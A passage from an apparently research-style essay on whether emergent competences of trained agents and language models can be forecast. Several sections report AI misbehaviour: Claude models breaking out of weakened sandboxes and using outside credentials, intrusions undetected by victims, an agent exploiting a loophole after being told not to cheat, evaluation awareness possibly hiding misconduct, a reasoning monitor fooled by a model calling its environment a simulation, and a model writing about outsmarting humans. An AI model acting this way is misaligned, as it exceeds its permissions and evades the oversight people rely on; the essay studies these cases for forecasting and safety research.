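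The newest models misbehaved much less than Mythos 5. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, covers a test in a weakened sandbox in which Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The figures in 杨's report are lower, at 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 0.6–1.6% for the newest models, probably because they only count use without reasonable authorisation. For the newest models, the success of a forecast would depend heavily on its wording:

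| Forecast for one scenario | How often it would be right |
| --- | --- |
| The model will reach outside the sandbox, or try to | 21–32% |
| The model will use credentials or files from outside | About 3% |
| The model will use something from outside without reasonable authorisation | 0.6–1.6% |

A forecaster who used the 39% for Mythos 5 as a base rate for its successors would have been wrong by a factor of more than ten within months. Anthropic has not fully established why the rate fell, but its researchers think training on respecting boundaries may have helped, according to 杨. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company had also paused some of its riskier training environments until staff could review them by hand. Removing flaws from training matters for later behaviour too, because training can't reward a model for exploiting a flaw that is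 no longer there.

The effect of instructions is clearer, because the model stays the same. When the researchers described the sandbox and its rules, and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, its attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68–96%. But in a METR study described in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, an Anthropic agent used a loophole after its programmer had told it not to cheat.

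The rate of unauthorised use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for five other models when instructions, a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on each action were in place. If each model went through about 1,700 scenarios once, a model with no observed cases could still have a true rate of nearly 0.2%, or almost 20 cases in 10,000 equally tempting situations.

### Agents that behave differently in tests

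The low rates might also reflect the models' ability to recognise a test. This can happen without any language or reasoning, as in an old case from digital evolution described by Lehman and colleagues. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, the system measured its speed in a separate test environment and removed it if it had become faster. The population eventually sped up anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria changed the inputs to match the normal environment, and the programs evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, so some of them still passed the test.

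Claude models are different, but they pose a similar problem for forecasters. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's audit found signs that test awareness affected a choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

By a rough calculation, test awareness at the level found in the audit could explain a little under half of the fall from 39% to 3.1%. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 would use outside resources in 39% of scenarios, as Mythos 5 did, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised 43% of the scenarios, as in the audit, its rate would be 22%. It would have to recognise 92% of them for the rate to fall to 3.1%. The true share might be higher or lower, because the audit used different scenarios and could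 only detect awareness that showed up in its measurements.

### Exploits that nobody counted

Lists of exploits make flaw exploitation look more certain than it is. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and chose the best of 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. A researcher whose agents had never exploited anything had nothing to send in. But many researchers who find an exploit fix the bug and start again without publishing what they found. We can't tell from the collection whether exploits turn up in one project out of a hundred or in most of them.

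The studies that counted cases are better evidence, but each has a selection problem. Pan and colleagues chose faults they found interesting, and the Siren team deliberately made its scenarios tempting. Searching a large number of ordinary runs avoids this, but the result then depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. That makes seven runs in 481 million, or one in 69 million, but most of those runs probably never gave the model a way out, so the figure is useless for estimating what a model will do when it has one.

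Some exploits may also escape notice. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had detected the intrusions. Anthropic later tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning described the environment as a simulation and the monitor treated that description as accurate.

Designers can estimate how many undiscovered flaws a simulator has by planting some known ones. Suppose they plant ten, and the agents exploit six of them along with three that nobody planted. If the planted flaws are about as easy to find as the others, the agents have found roughly 60% of each kind, so the simulator probably had about five unplanted flaws, two of which are still undiscovered. The assumption about difficulty is the weak point, because designers can only plant the kinds of flaw they can imagine.

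## Forecasts from measurements taken before or early in training

Designers can measure an agent before training or early in it, and forecast from what they find. The most thorough attempts come from reinforcement learning on language models, because these agents already have a great deal of knowledge before that training begins, and researchers can sample their behaviour at that point. Depending on the method, researchers forecast a score, a named ability or a behaviour.

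### Self-checking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had taught to reason by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model that had only learned to continue text. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek gave the model no worked solutions to imitate, and rewarded it for correct answers and for following a required format, with the reasoning before the answer. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

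R1-Zero's answers also grew longer, and it began to go back over its own steps, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark the places where the model reconsiders. DeepSeek did not explicitly reward self-checking, so training seemed to have produced a general competence that the model did not have before. This was not open-ended training, since the questions did not change in response to what the model learned, but the forecasting problem is the same. The better-known model, R1, can't show whether training created this competence, because DeepSeek first collected thousands of examples of human-like thinking for it, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains.

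The simplest check is to test the base model before training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 mathematics problems and found that its responses already included self-reflection fairly often, with words such as "Aha" and "wait". Self-reflection was more frequent in R1-Zero's responses, but it was not necessarily associated with higher accuracy. Attempts to reproduce R1-Zero with other models gave similar results. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions one in which self-reflection was present at epoch 0, before any training. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) examined the components that control self-checking in a small trained model and found that similar components seem to play the same role in its base model.

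The most systematic evidence comes from *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which counted how often models wrote a single word, "wait", before and after different kinds of training. In 18 reinforcement learning runs from base models that lacked the word, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but only one of the trained models wrote "wait" more than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. Another model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and it used the word four times in nearly 2.4 million tokens. The last column of the table applies Laplace's rule to these counts.

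| Training | Models that write "wait" afterwards | Forecast for the next model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning on a base without the word | 1 of 18 | 10% |
| Imitating reasoning traces, from a base without the word | 13 of 14 | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 91% |

The 18 runs started from only nine base models, so the 10% is less precise than it looks. A forecaster could still have learned most of what there was to know about the word from a few hundred responses sampled before training, but not how its frequency would change. Two published training recipes made the word more common, while Kou and colleagues' own recipe eliminated it from a model that had learned it by imitation.

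To forecast self-checking, however, researchers need to measure the behaviour itself, because a model can check its work without writing "wait". *Understanding Aha Moments* describes one replication in which the model corrected itself in complex ways but never took on R1-Zero's conversational tone. The large gains in accuracy without the word suggest that much of the improvement does not require self-checking in words, or that models check in ways the count misses.

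### Four habits and two base models

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, did this for four habits:

- **Verification:** checking an intermediate result.
- **Backtracking:** abandoning an approach that is failing.
- **Subgoal setting:** breaking a problem into steps.
- **Backward chaining:** working back from the desired result.

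Their test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. If the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A program can generate unlimited puzzles of this kind and check the answers.

The team trained two base models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same algorithm for 250 steps. Both started with low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, compared with 30% for Llama. Before training, Qwen already showed all four habits more often than Llama, especially verification and backtracking. Even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters seldom backtracked.

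Gandhi and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that occur in successful attempts. A simplified model shows how much the starting rate matters. Suppose that attempts with backtracking succeed 30% of the time and attempts without it 10%, and that in each round the model learns to imitate its own successes. If q<sub>k</sub> is the share of attempts that use backtracking in round k, then

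$$\frac{q_{k+1}}{1-q_{k+1}} = 3\,\frac{q_k}{1-q_k}.$$

A model that starts out backtracking in 20% of its responses passes 50% after two rounds of training. A model that starts at 0.1% needs seven rounds, and one that starts at zero never reaches 50%. A forecaster may not be able to tell the last two apart, because a sample of 200 responses from the 0.1% model has an 82% chance of containing no backtracking.

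Comparing Qwen and Llama can't show that the habits caused the difference, since the models differ in many other ways. The team therefore gave Llama chosen habits by fine-tuning it on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display them, and then trained it again.

| What Llama imitated before reinforcement learning | Result on Countdown |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | About 30% |
| Empty reasoning, or filler text of the same length | About 30–35% |
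| Solutions with all four habits | Comparable to Qwen or better |
| Wrong solutions with all four habits | The same as with correct solutions |

The result with filler text rules out the explanation that Llama only needed room to write more. The result with wrong solutions suggests that Llama lacked the habits rather than examples of correct arithmetic. Continuing Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in the four habits had a similar effect, while text selected to lack them helped little.

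This is better evidence for a forecast than anything in hide-and-seek or XLand, because the researchers changed the measured quantity and the outcome changed with it. It supports the forecast that if a small model seldom verifies or backtracks, it will gain little from reinforcement learning on a task like Countdown. It doesn't support the forecast that training will strengthen whatever habits a model starts with. When Llama began with all four habits, training strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened the other two. Yet each of those two survived when Llama had been taught only that habit and backtracking.

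Countdown also rewards the kind of search that backtracking provides, and Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to favour other habits. The measurements may also be unreliable, because a language model, GPT-4o-mini, identified the habits in the responses, and Kou and colleagues found that such judges can reverse the trends that human readers see. Qwen also changed how it checked its work during training. Early on it wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later it just tried combinations until one worked, so a probe for checks stated in words would have recorded a decline.

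### A model that sets its own tasks

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) brought this kind of training closer to open-endedness by having one language model both propose the tasks and solve them. Every task concerns a short program, its input and its output. In deduction the model predicts the output from the program and input, in abduction it finds an input that makes the program give a known output, and in induction it writes a program that fits example inputs and outputs. A computer runs the code to check the answers. The designers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

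The solver earns reward for correct answers. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's average success rate r̄ over several attempts at the proposed task:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The proposer gets no reward for a task that the solver always or never solves. The formula favours tasks that are nearly impossible for the solver, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a task solved once and 0.5 for a task solved four times. As the solver improves, tasks that used to bring high rewards stop doing so, and the proposer has to find harder ones.

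The trained models behaved differently on each type of task. In abduction they tried one input after another until the output matched, and their answers lengthened the most. In deduction they stepped through the code and noted intermediate values. In induction they checked their program against each example and often wrote plan-like comments between the lines of code. Someone who knew the three task types could have forecast most of this, much as experimentation was the obvious forecast from the repeated trials in AdA's tasks. If an input can only be found by guessing and checking, a successful model will do that. The planning comments are harder to predict from the rules, since a program runs equally well without them.

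The gain from training again depended on the starting model. Three Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points on average across coding and mathematics tests. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.2. A designer extrapolating from the Qwen results by size would have expected the Llama model to gain more than ten points.

In one passage of its reasoning, the same Llama model wrote about wanting to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", which the team calls an "uh-oh moment". The tasks did not call for such a remark. The team saw only several passages of this kind, and they were text rather than actions, but a forecast based on the task types would not have included them.

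### New strategies and rare ones

How much a forecaster can learn from the base model depends on whether this training creates abilities or brings out existing ones. A common test for existing abilities is to give the base model many attempts at each problem. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt will look incapable after 16 attempts, because its chance of solving it at least once is only 1.6%. With 1,024 attempts, that chance rises to 64%.

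In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) applied this test to two Absolute Zero models. The trained models did better with few attempts and the base models did slightly better with many, though the base models' advantage was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what self-play can achieve, because training cannot give probability to solutions that the base model would never produce. This limit would let a forecaster rule out almost nothing, because a language model gives some probability to almost any text.

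More recent evidence is mixed. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. They sampled 16 responses from each version to each of 240 questions and sorted them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On one coding problem, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a much faster binary search.

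A strategy missing from 16 of the base model's responses is not necessarily new, because a strategy the model uses 5% of the time will be absent from 16 responses 44% of the time. Even so, a forecast based on such a small sample would have missed the strategy behind about one response in eight. Cheng and colleagues also found that the same mathematics training changed the scores of Qwen and Gemma, a Google model, in opposite directions on many tests outside mathematics, so knowing the training data was not enough to tell which abilities would improve.

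### Extrapolating a score

The most accurate forecasts in this field are of scores. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the early part of a training run and used it to predict the rest. If R<sub>C</sub> is the share of problems solved after an amount of computing C, the curve is

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

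R<sub>0</sub> is the starting score, and A is the ceiling. C<sub>mid</sub> is the amount of compute needed to reach half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of processor time closely matched the score at 100,000 hours. Three separate runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another.

In 2023, Jacob Hilton, Jie Tang and John Schulman pointed out that an agent's average return in a game may not rise smoothly. They instead measured performance by the minimum compute that any model in a family needs to reach the same return, and this measure followed a power law.

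A curve that is about to flatten is easy to extrapolate. In a hypothetical run with R<sub>0</sub> = 0.2, A = 0.6, C<sub>mid</sub> = 2,000 hours and B = 2, the score is 0.576 at 8,000 hours and 0.594 at 16,000, so a forecast of no change would be off by less than 0.02. Khatri and colleagues' forecasts did better than a forecast of no change where curves cross. Models allowed to write longer answers learned more slowly at first, but curves fitted early correctly showed them ending up ahead.

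The method leaves out roughly the first 1,500 hours of training and works only for recipes that stay stable. Its predictions are for new problems of the same kind as those in training. In runs with small batches, scores on such problems kept rising while scores on other tests stagnated. Cheng and colleagues found that the reliability of similar curves varied with the training data and the subject.

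A forecast of a model's score doesn't show how the model will solve the problems, because many strategies can produce the same score. A curve fitted to Qwen's Countdown scores could have predicted the final 60% without any sign that the model would stop checking its work in words.

### Bringing an ability forward by fine-tuning

A score can be extrapolated only once it has started to change. Some abilities stay at the level of chance in small models and then appear in larger ones, so the early measurements show no trend to fit. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) got around this problem in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* by fine-tuning models on examples of the task, which makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. With more examples, it appears in still weaker models. They measured this shift with different numbers of examples, then extrapolated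 back to the handful that fit in an ordinary prompt.

They measured a model's strength by its pretraining loss L, its average error in predicting text. Performance stays flat until the loss falls below a threshold E, which depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

$$\text{Performance} = a\,\max(E(D)-L,\,0)+b, \qquad E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha}+c.$$

The team estimated the constants from checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked the predicted threshold against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four predictions fell within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. The team then withheld the strongest of the small models to see how early a prediction could succeed.

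| Test | Ability | Furthest successful prediction, in training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | Answering exam questions in many subjects | 4.3 times ahead |
| GSM8K | Solving school mathematics problems | 3.9 times ahead |
| CoLA | Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times ahead |
| CommonsenseQA | Using everyday knowledge | 1.9 times ahead |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the predictions worked. They count the earliest successful prediction, even though a later one failed on GSM8K. The larger models also already existed, and the team compared several formulas on the same four tests. The team did make one forecast beyond the models it had. It predicted that the LLaMA 2 family would begin to solve problems from APPS, a hard coding test, at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but it had no model of that size to check this against.

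Unlike a fitted score, this method forecasts when a named ability will appear, but researchers must first name the ability and supply examples of it. OpenAI could not have used it to predict box surfing, because no one would have known what to fine-tune the agents on. It might have helped with an expected competence such as building shelters, where researchers could have given early agents a little extra practice and seen how quickly they learned. But Snell and colleagues studied models that learn from text, and even fully trained hide-and-seek agents had no advantage in learning the shelter task.

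### A registered forecast of one ability

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) comes closest to the standard for a general forecast, with the ability, test, pass mark and margin of error all fixed in advance. Howe predicted when small language models would learn induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has appeared before. Earlier research had shown that a simpler component, which attends to the previous token, forms first. Howe's rule predicts that induction will follow 825 to 1,125 training steps after this component passes a set strength.

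Howe developed the alarm rule on 30 runs that differed only in their seeds. Induction appeared in these runs between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, and the order in which it went off across runs almost exactly matched the order in which induction appeared. A rule based on training loss ordered the runs just as well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected the ability as it appeared. Howe then fixed and published the alarm rule before training new models. The prediction was right in all ten runs with a wider network and in nine of ten on a different artificial language.

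Howe also tested for false alarms by training models that could not learn induction, for example by removing all repetition from their data. The alarm never went off in the first language. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful apart from induction, and the alarm went off in all ten runs where induction was impossible. When Howe required an early sign of the ability itself as well as the component, there were no false alarms in ten runs, though ten runs are too few to rule them out.

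The fixed delay failed when Howe changed the learning rate or the batch size, either of which could more than double it. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the way to induction, and a rule based on that proportion passed a further registered test in all five runs. The alarm comes too late to help a designer decide whether to start training, and a designer who wanted to stop a run would have about a sixth of the time to induction left.

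Howe acknowledges obstacles to applying the rule to the largest models. Most abilities of concern have no known precursor, and a company that trains one large model has no failed runs on which to test for false alarms. The rule also depends on researchers having already worked out how induction works inside the model. They would have to do the same for competences such as exploration or tool use before applying the rule to them.

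### Predicting what an agent will do

People can also forecast behaviour by judgement. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), Alex Turner, who led the work on power-seeking and writes as TurnTrout, invited readers to predict an agent's behaviour and inner workings before seeing the results. The agent had learned to find cheese in generated mazes, and during training the cheese was always near the top right corner. Turner's team had also recorded their own predictions throughout the project to guard against hindsight bias.

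When the cheese was away from the corner, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Anyone who predicted only one of these was wrong. Predicting both was correct, but less useful than predicting when the agent would do each. The team had the impression that the agent went to the cheese more readily when the cheese, the corner and the point where the routes divided were close together, as they had been in training. A reader could have given a probability for each maze that the agent would go to the cheese, and anyone could then have scored those forecasts. Free descriptions can only be graded informally, so they give no success rate to compare with Howe's.

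These were predictions about an agent that had finished training, which is easier than predicting what training will produce. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) automates the same kind of forecast for language models. A second model reads one piece of a language model's reasoning and predicts how consistent the first model's answers would be if it ran again, and how sensitive they would be to changes in the question. The second model beat strong models that only read the reasoning. But it learned from the results of questioning the first model many times, which requires that the first model already exist.

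### The length of a task

The best-known forecast of AI progress is about the length of tasks that models can complete, rather than a particular ability or behaviour. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR define a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), rapid progress made longer ones necessary. In November 2026 METR reported that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set. If that rate held for another year, the longest horizon would be about 270 hours.

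This forecast covers many models rather than one training run, and it will be wrong if the next models depart from the trend. But models with the same horizon could work in different ways. Of three models that each finish half of the 27-hour tasks, one might verify every step, another might start again whenever something breaks, and a third might owe part of its score to reward hacking that the graders missed. To tell them apart, an evaluator would have to read the records of their work or give them probe tasks, such as one with a planted error that only a model in the habit of checking would find.

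## What the cases share and where they differ

Before training, no one published a probability that the main competence would appear in any of the seven cases. Yet there were often good reasons to expect it, and sometimes these had been in print for years.

| Competence | Grounds for expecting it | Recorded before training? | Did it recur? | What removed or limited it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
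| Tool use in hide-and-seek | Objects block sight, and agents can move and lock them | No, the designers described their expectations afterwards | Yes, in three seeds | Small batches and less varied arenas stopped the later stages |
| Experimentation in XLand | Varied goals, and an early reward for changing things | No | Unknown, as there was one line of training | It did not extend to other players |
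| Exploration in AdA | Hidden rules, repeated trials and memory | The argument was in print, but nobody applied it to AdA | Five seeds scored alike | A plain recurrent memory |
| World models | A proof about agents that achieve many multi-step goals | Yes, but only as a conditional claim | In ten agents with built-in models | Goals only one step ahead |
| Robustness in *Digital Red Queen* | Each program has to beat a growing list of rivals | The design aimed at it, without a number | On average over 96 runs | A single fixed opponent |
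| Flaw exploitation | Training reinforces whatever earns reward | Only as a broad trend, in 2022 | Often, at rates that depended on the situation | Repairs, instructions and automatic checks |
| Self-checking in language models | The base model already does it, and it helps | Only for a simpler ability, induction | Usually, if the base model already did it | A base model that seldom does it |

A competence can recur reliably even if no one made a checkable prediction of it beforehand. In hide-and-seek, for example, Baker and colleagues saw all six stages, including tool use, even when each agent had its own network instead of a shared one. By contrast, the claim about world models is the most exact of the seven, but it has the least support from agents that had to develop the competence for themselves.

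Runs of *Digital Red Queen* converged, which suggested to Kumar and colleagues "a universal attractor in phenotype space", a way of behaving towards which separate runs drift. Six years earlier, Ecoffet and colleagues had raised the possibility of "predictable and exploitable attractors" in open-ended systems. They gave a reason to look for regularities but did not forecast one, because they did not say what the attractors would be.

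### Four conditions for a general forecast

The grounds in the table come down to four conditions. The task has to reward the competence. The environment has to afford it, meaning that it contains what an agent needs to practise it. The agent has to be able to represent it, and training has to be able to reach it. If all four are necessary and together they are enough, the probability of the competence C is

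$$P(C) = P(\text{rewarded}) \times P(\text{afforded}) \times P(\text{representable}) \times P(\text{reachable}),$$

where each factor assumes that the conditions before it hold. Four factors of 90% give 66%. If one of them is 20% instead, the result is 15%, so a forecaster should spend most effort on the weakest condition. The formula is for competences that training has to create. A pretrained language model can bring a competence with it that the new task neither rewards nor needs.

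**The task rewards the competence.** Richens and colleagues proved that an agent whose goals all concern the next step can perform perfectly without a world model, so its success is no reason to forecast that it will have one.

**The environment allows the competence.** In a simpler arena that Baker and colleagues call the quadrant, agents can lock boxes but not ramps, so a forecast that hiders will lock the ramps must fail. But the hiders pulled the ramp into their room before they blocked the doorways, so a forecast that they would keep ramps away from the seekers would have been right. Ruling out one action makes the general forecast fail only if agents have no other route to the competence. XLand's training worlds gave agents no way to learn caution around pits, because they had no inescapable pits.

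**The agent can represent the competence.** AdA's tasks allowed and rewarded exploration, but plain recurrent networks still did not learn to adapt. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* compared networks of the same total size, so the failure came from the kind of memory, not a shortage of parameters.

**Training can reach the competence.** Llama was trained on the same puzzles and with the same algorithm as Qwen, but it seldom backtracked at the start and gained much less. When Gandhi and colleagues first trained Qwen to give answers with empty reasoning, it stopped exploring the habits that had helped it, even though the task still rewarded those habits and the network could clearly represent them.

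A failure doesn't always show which condition was missing. In one variant of hide-and-seek, hiders earned extra reward for eating food that kept reappearing somewhere in a central square, so they needed a fort around the whole square. They learned to build one after 15 billion samples when the square was a sixth as wide as the arena, and after 45 billion when it was a fifth as wide. When it was a quarter as wide, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. The eight available boxes may have been too few to enclose the largest square, the food may not have been worth the risk of exposure, or training may never have got past half-built forts that protected nobody. Giving the hiders more boxes would test the first explanation, and starting some episodes with the large fort nearly complete would test the last.

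### Naming competences after the event

A sceptic could accept every result in the table and still deny that anyone predicted them. Researchers watch an open-ended system for weeks or months and then describe what they saw. The XLand team called its agent's behaviour "experimentation" after watching it shuffle cubes, and suggested that the agent was "initially confused". If there are enough names to choose from, one will fit by luck. Suppose researchers would recognise any of 20 competences, and each has an independent 10% chance of appearing in some form in a given project. The chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. A report that some interesting competence emerged is then almost no evidence that anyone could have predicted that particular competence.

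Researchers can also widen a category to fit the result. Baker and colleagues concede that the large fort they expected in the food-protection game "did not emerge", but they then describe the trap around the seekers as fort-building, which turns a failed prediction about forts into a successful one.

The term "world model" can be stretched even further. Zhu notes that even an action policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model of the world. On that view every agent has a world model, and the forecast can't fail. Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970 has the same weakness. It concludes that an agent able to control a system is in some sense a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem actually establishes, under strong assumptions, that an agent that minimises the entropy, or disorder, of its environment must act deterministically. Conant and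 Ashby then interpret the agent's fixed rule as the model, so even a controller that took the same action in every situation could count as a model of its system.

Unreported failures make the evidence look better still. If a competence appears in 30% of projects, and teams publish 90% of the projects where it appears but only 20% of the others, it will appear in 66% of the published projects (0.27 out of 0.41). A forecaster who used 66% as the base rate would be far too confident that the competence will appear in the next project. Vague categories further reduce the number of reported failures, because they let teams describe almost any result as a success.

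### What definitions and probe tasks can fix

The sceptic is right about most of the filmed behaviour, but the objection is weaker where researchers used a definition or test that the agents could fail.

Richens and colleagues' definition requires an agent's choices to determine the transition probabilities to within a stated error, which rules out the controller that always takes the same action. Their proof needs success on only a small, specified set of goals, not every goal of a given depth, so researchers could write down in advance which goals an agent must achieve before they credit it with a world model.

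Probe tasks have already contradicted what films of the agents suggest. In hide-and-seek, the construction tests did not show the agents getting better at handling objects from one stage to the next, though anyone who watched them would say that they did. In the counting test, the first-stage agents did far better than their successors, which had lost the ability. The XLand team set an 80% accuracy threshold for reading facts from the agent's network, and some facts missed it. One was the full state of the agent's goal, including the options it wasn't pursuing, which missed the threshold in every part of the network that the team examined.

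A probe task can mislead in two ways. Researchers who wrote it after watching the agents may have fitted it to behaviour they had already seen, and papers seldom report when the probe was written. The probe may also supply the competence it is meant to detect. Richens and colleagues warn of this for tests that train a second program to read facts from an agent's network, because the knowledge could be in the second program instead of the agent.

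The cases come out of this unequally:

- **World models** survive, as a conditional claim.
- **AdA's exploration** survives. The argument for it was four years old, and DeepMind kept every probe task out of the training set.
- **Self-checking** survives in part. Gandhi and colleagues chose their four habits after seeing Qwen pull ahead of Llama, which is naming after the event. But they then gave the habits to Llama and trained it again, and this could easily have made no difference.
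- **Flaw exploitation** survives where researchers count a definite act, such as using credentials from outside a sandbox. It doesn't survive where "flaw" means whatever the designers happened to dislike.
- **Robustness in Core War** survives because it is a count of wins and ties against programs that people wrote. The convergence between runs was a discovery, which others can now try to forecast.
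- **Tool use in hide-and-seek** survives as a competence within that game, but not as a general skill with objects.
- **Experimentation in XLand** does not survive, because the films can't distinguish it from blind shuffling.

### Competences that the designers build in

Some of the surviving forecasts may be too easy. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues) describes abduction, one of its training tasks, as "resembling trial-and-error or online search", and also lists trial and error among the behaviours that emerged from training. Because the task already calls for trial and error, it is easy to predict that a model that learns to do it well will behave this way.

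How serious the objection is depends on how the competence relates to the task. A task requires a competence if no agent can score well without it, and merely allows it if agents can score well either way. Competences that nobody intended also arise, from the difference that Ecoffet and colleagues describe between a designer's "ideal objective" and the "explicit incentives" that the algorithm rewards.

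If a task requires a competence, forecasting that competence amounts to forecasting that training will succeed, as with AdA. Similarly, breeders who selected foxes for tameness knew what trait successful selection would produce, but not whether it would work or how fast. They had tame foxes within 30 generations.

Some regularities follow from the algorithm and take no skill to predict. Within a run of *Digital Red Queen*, the winners' behaviour changes less each round. Kumar and colleagues call this partly expected, because each new winner joins a longer list of opponents and so changes the contest less. Separate runs also become more alike, which Kumar and colleagues had no such reason to expect.

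Competences that a task allows but doesn't require emerge only some of the time. Baker and colleagues tried seven combinations of team size, boxes, starting positions and walls in hide-and-seek. All three combinations with random walls led to the full sequence. The four without walls stopped earlier, and in two of them the hiders ran away behind movable shields instead of building forts. It was safe to forecast that hiders in these arenas would use objects, but not that they would build forts. Forecasting such competences would show skill most clearly, because the designers haven't settled whether they will emerge, but researchers have recorded very few of these forecasts in advance.

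Forecasters of unintended competences have been better at predicting that something would happen than at predicting what it would be. Box surfing, Tierra's parasites and the intrusions by Claude models all fit the expectation that agents will use whatever their environment allows. Nobody named these behaviors beforehand, and nobody expected the intrusions to do such serious harm. Ecoffet and colleagues find the same pattern in ecology. Cane toads released in Australia caused widespread damage and had no effect on the problem they were meant to solve. A forecaster could have predicted that a new species would have side effects, but that prediction would not have identified which native animals to protect.

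### A fair forecasting test

A fair test would concentrate on competences that the task allows, with a few of the other kinds for comparison. For example, before training teams in a new version of hide-and-seek, researchers could publish a list of competences. Each entry would name the agents it applies to, the length of the run, a probe task and a pass mark. It would also give examples that would not qualify, so that nobody could later count a trap as a fort. The list should include some competences that the researchers think will not appear.

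Base rates should come from simpler runs. The quadrant arena has only one enclosed room, two boxes and one ramp, yet its agents still went through chasing, forts, ramp use and ramp defence. A forecaster who had seen those runs would deserve little credit for predicting the same four stages in the full arena, but a good deal for predicting box surfing.

The baseline also has to suit the claim. DeepMind trained a version of AdA for cooperative tasks and tested it on 216 tasks that a single player could solve. Two copies of the agent did much better together than one copy with a partner that acted at random, and DeepMind took this as a sign that the copies were dividing the work. But two competent agents that ignored each other might also finish sooner, because either could find the solution first. A better baseline would pair two copies that cannot see each other.

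The researchers then train with several seeds and report every run, including any they abandon. Ten seeds give only a rough estimate. If the true rate is 50%, the observed rate will typically be off by about 16 percentage points. Adding seeds soon requires a lot of compute. OpenAI's standard run took 34 hours to reach ramp defence, so ten would take 340 hours on the same hardware. Ten runs long enough for box surfing would take roughly 1,000 hours. It would make sense to try the test first on a system that needs little compute, such as Core War.

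Judges who have seen neither the forecasts nor the training settings decide which runs pass. They should work from unlabelled recordings, including some of untrained agents to measure how often the judges see a competence that isn't there. They should also note any way of earning reward not on the list. Forecasters can't name such a competence in advance, but they can give a probability that the judges will find one.

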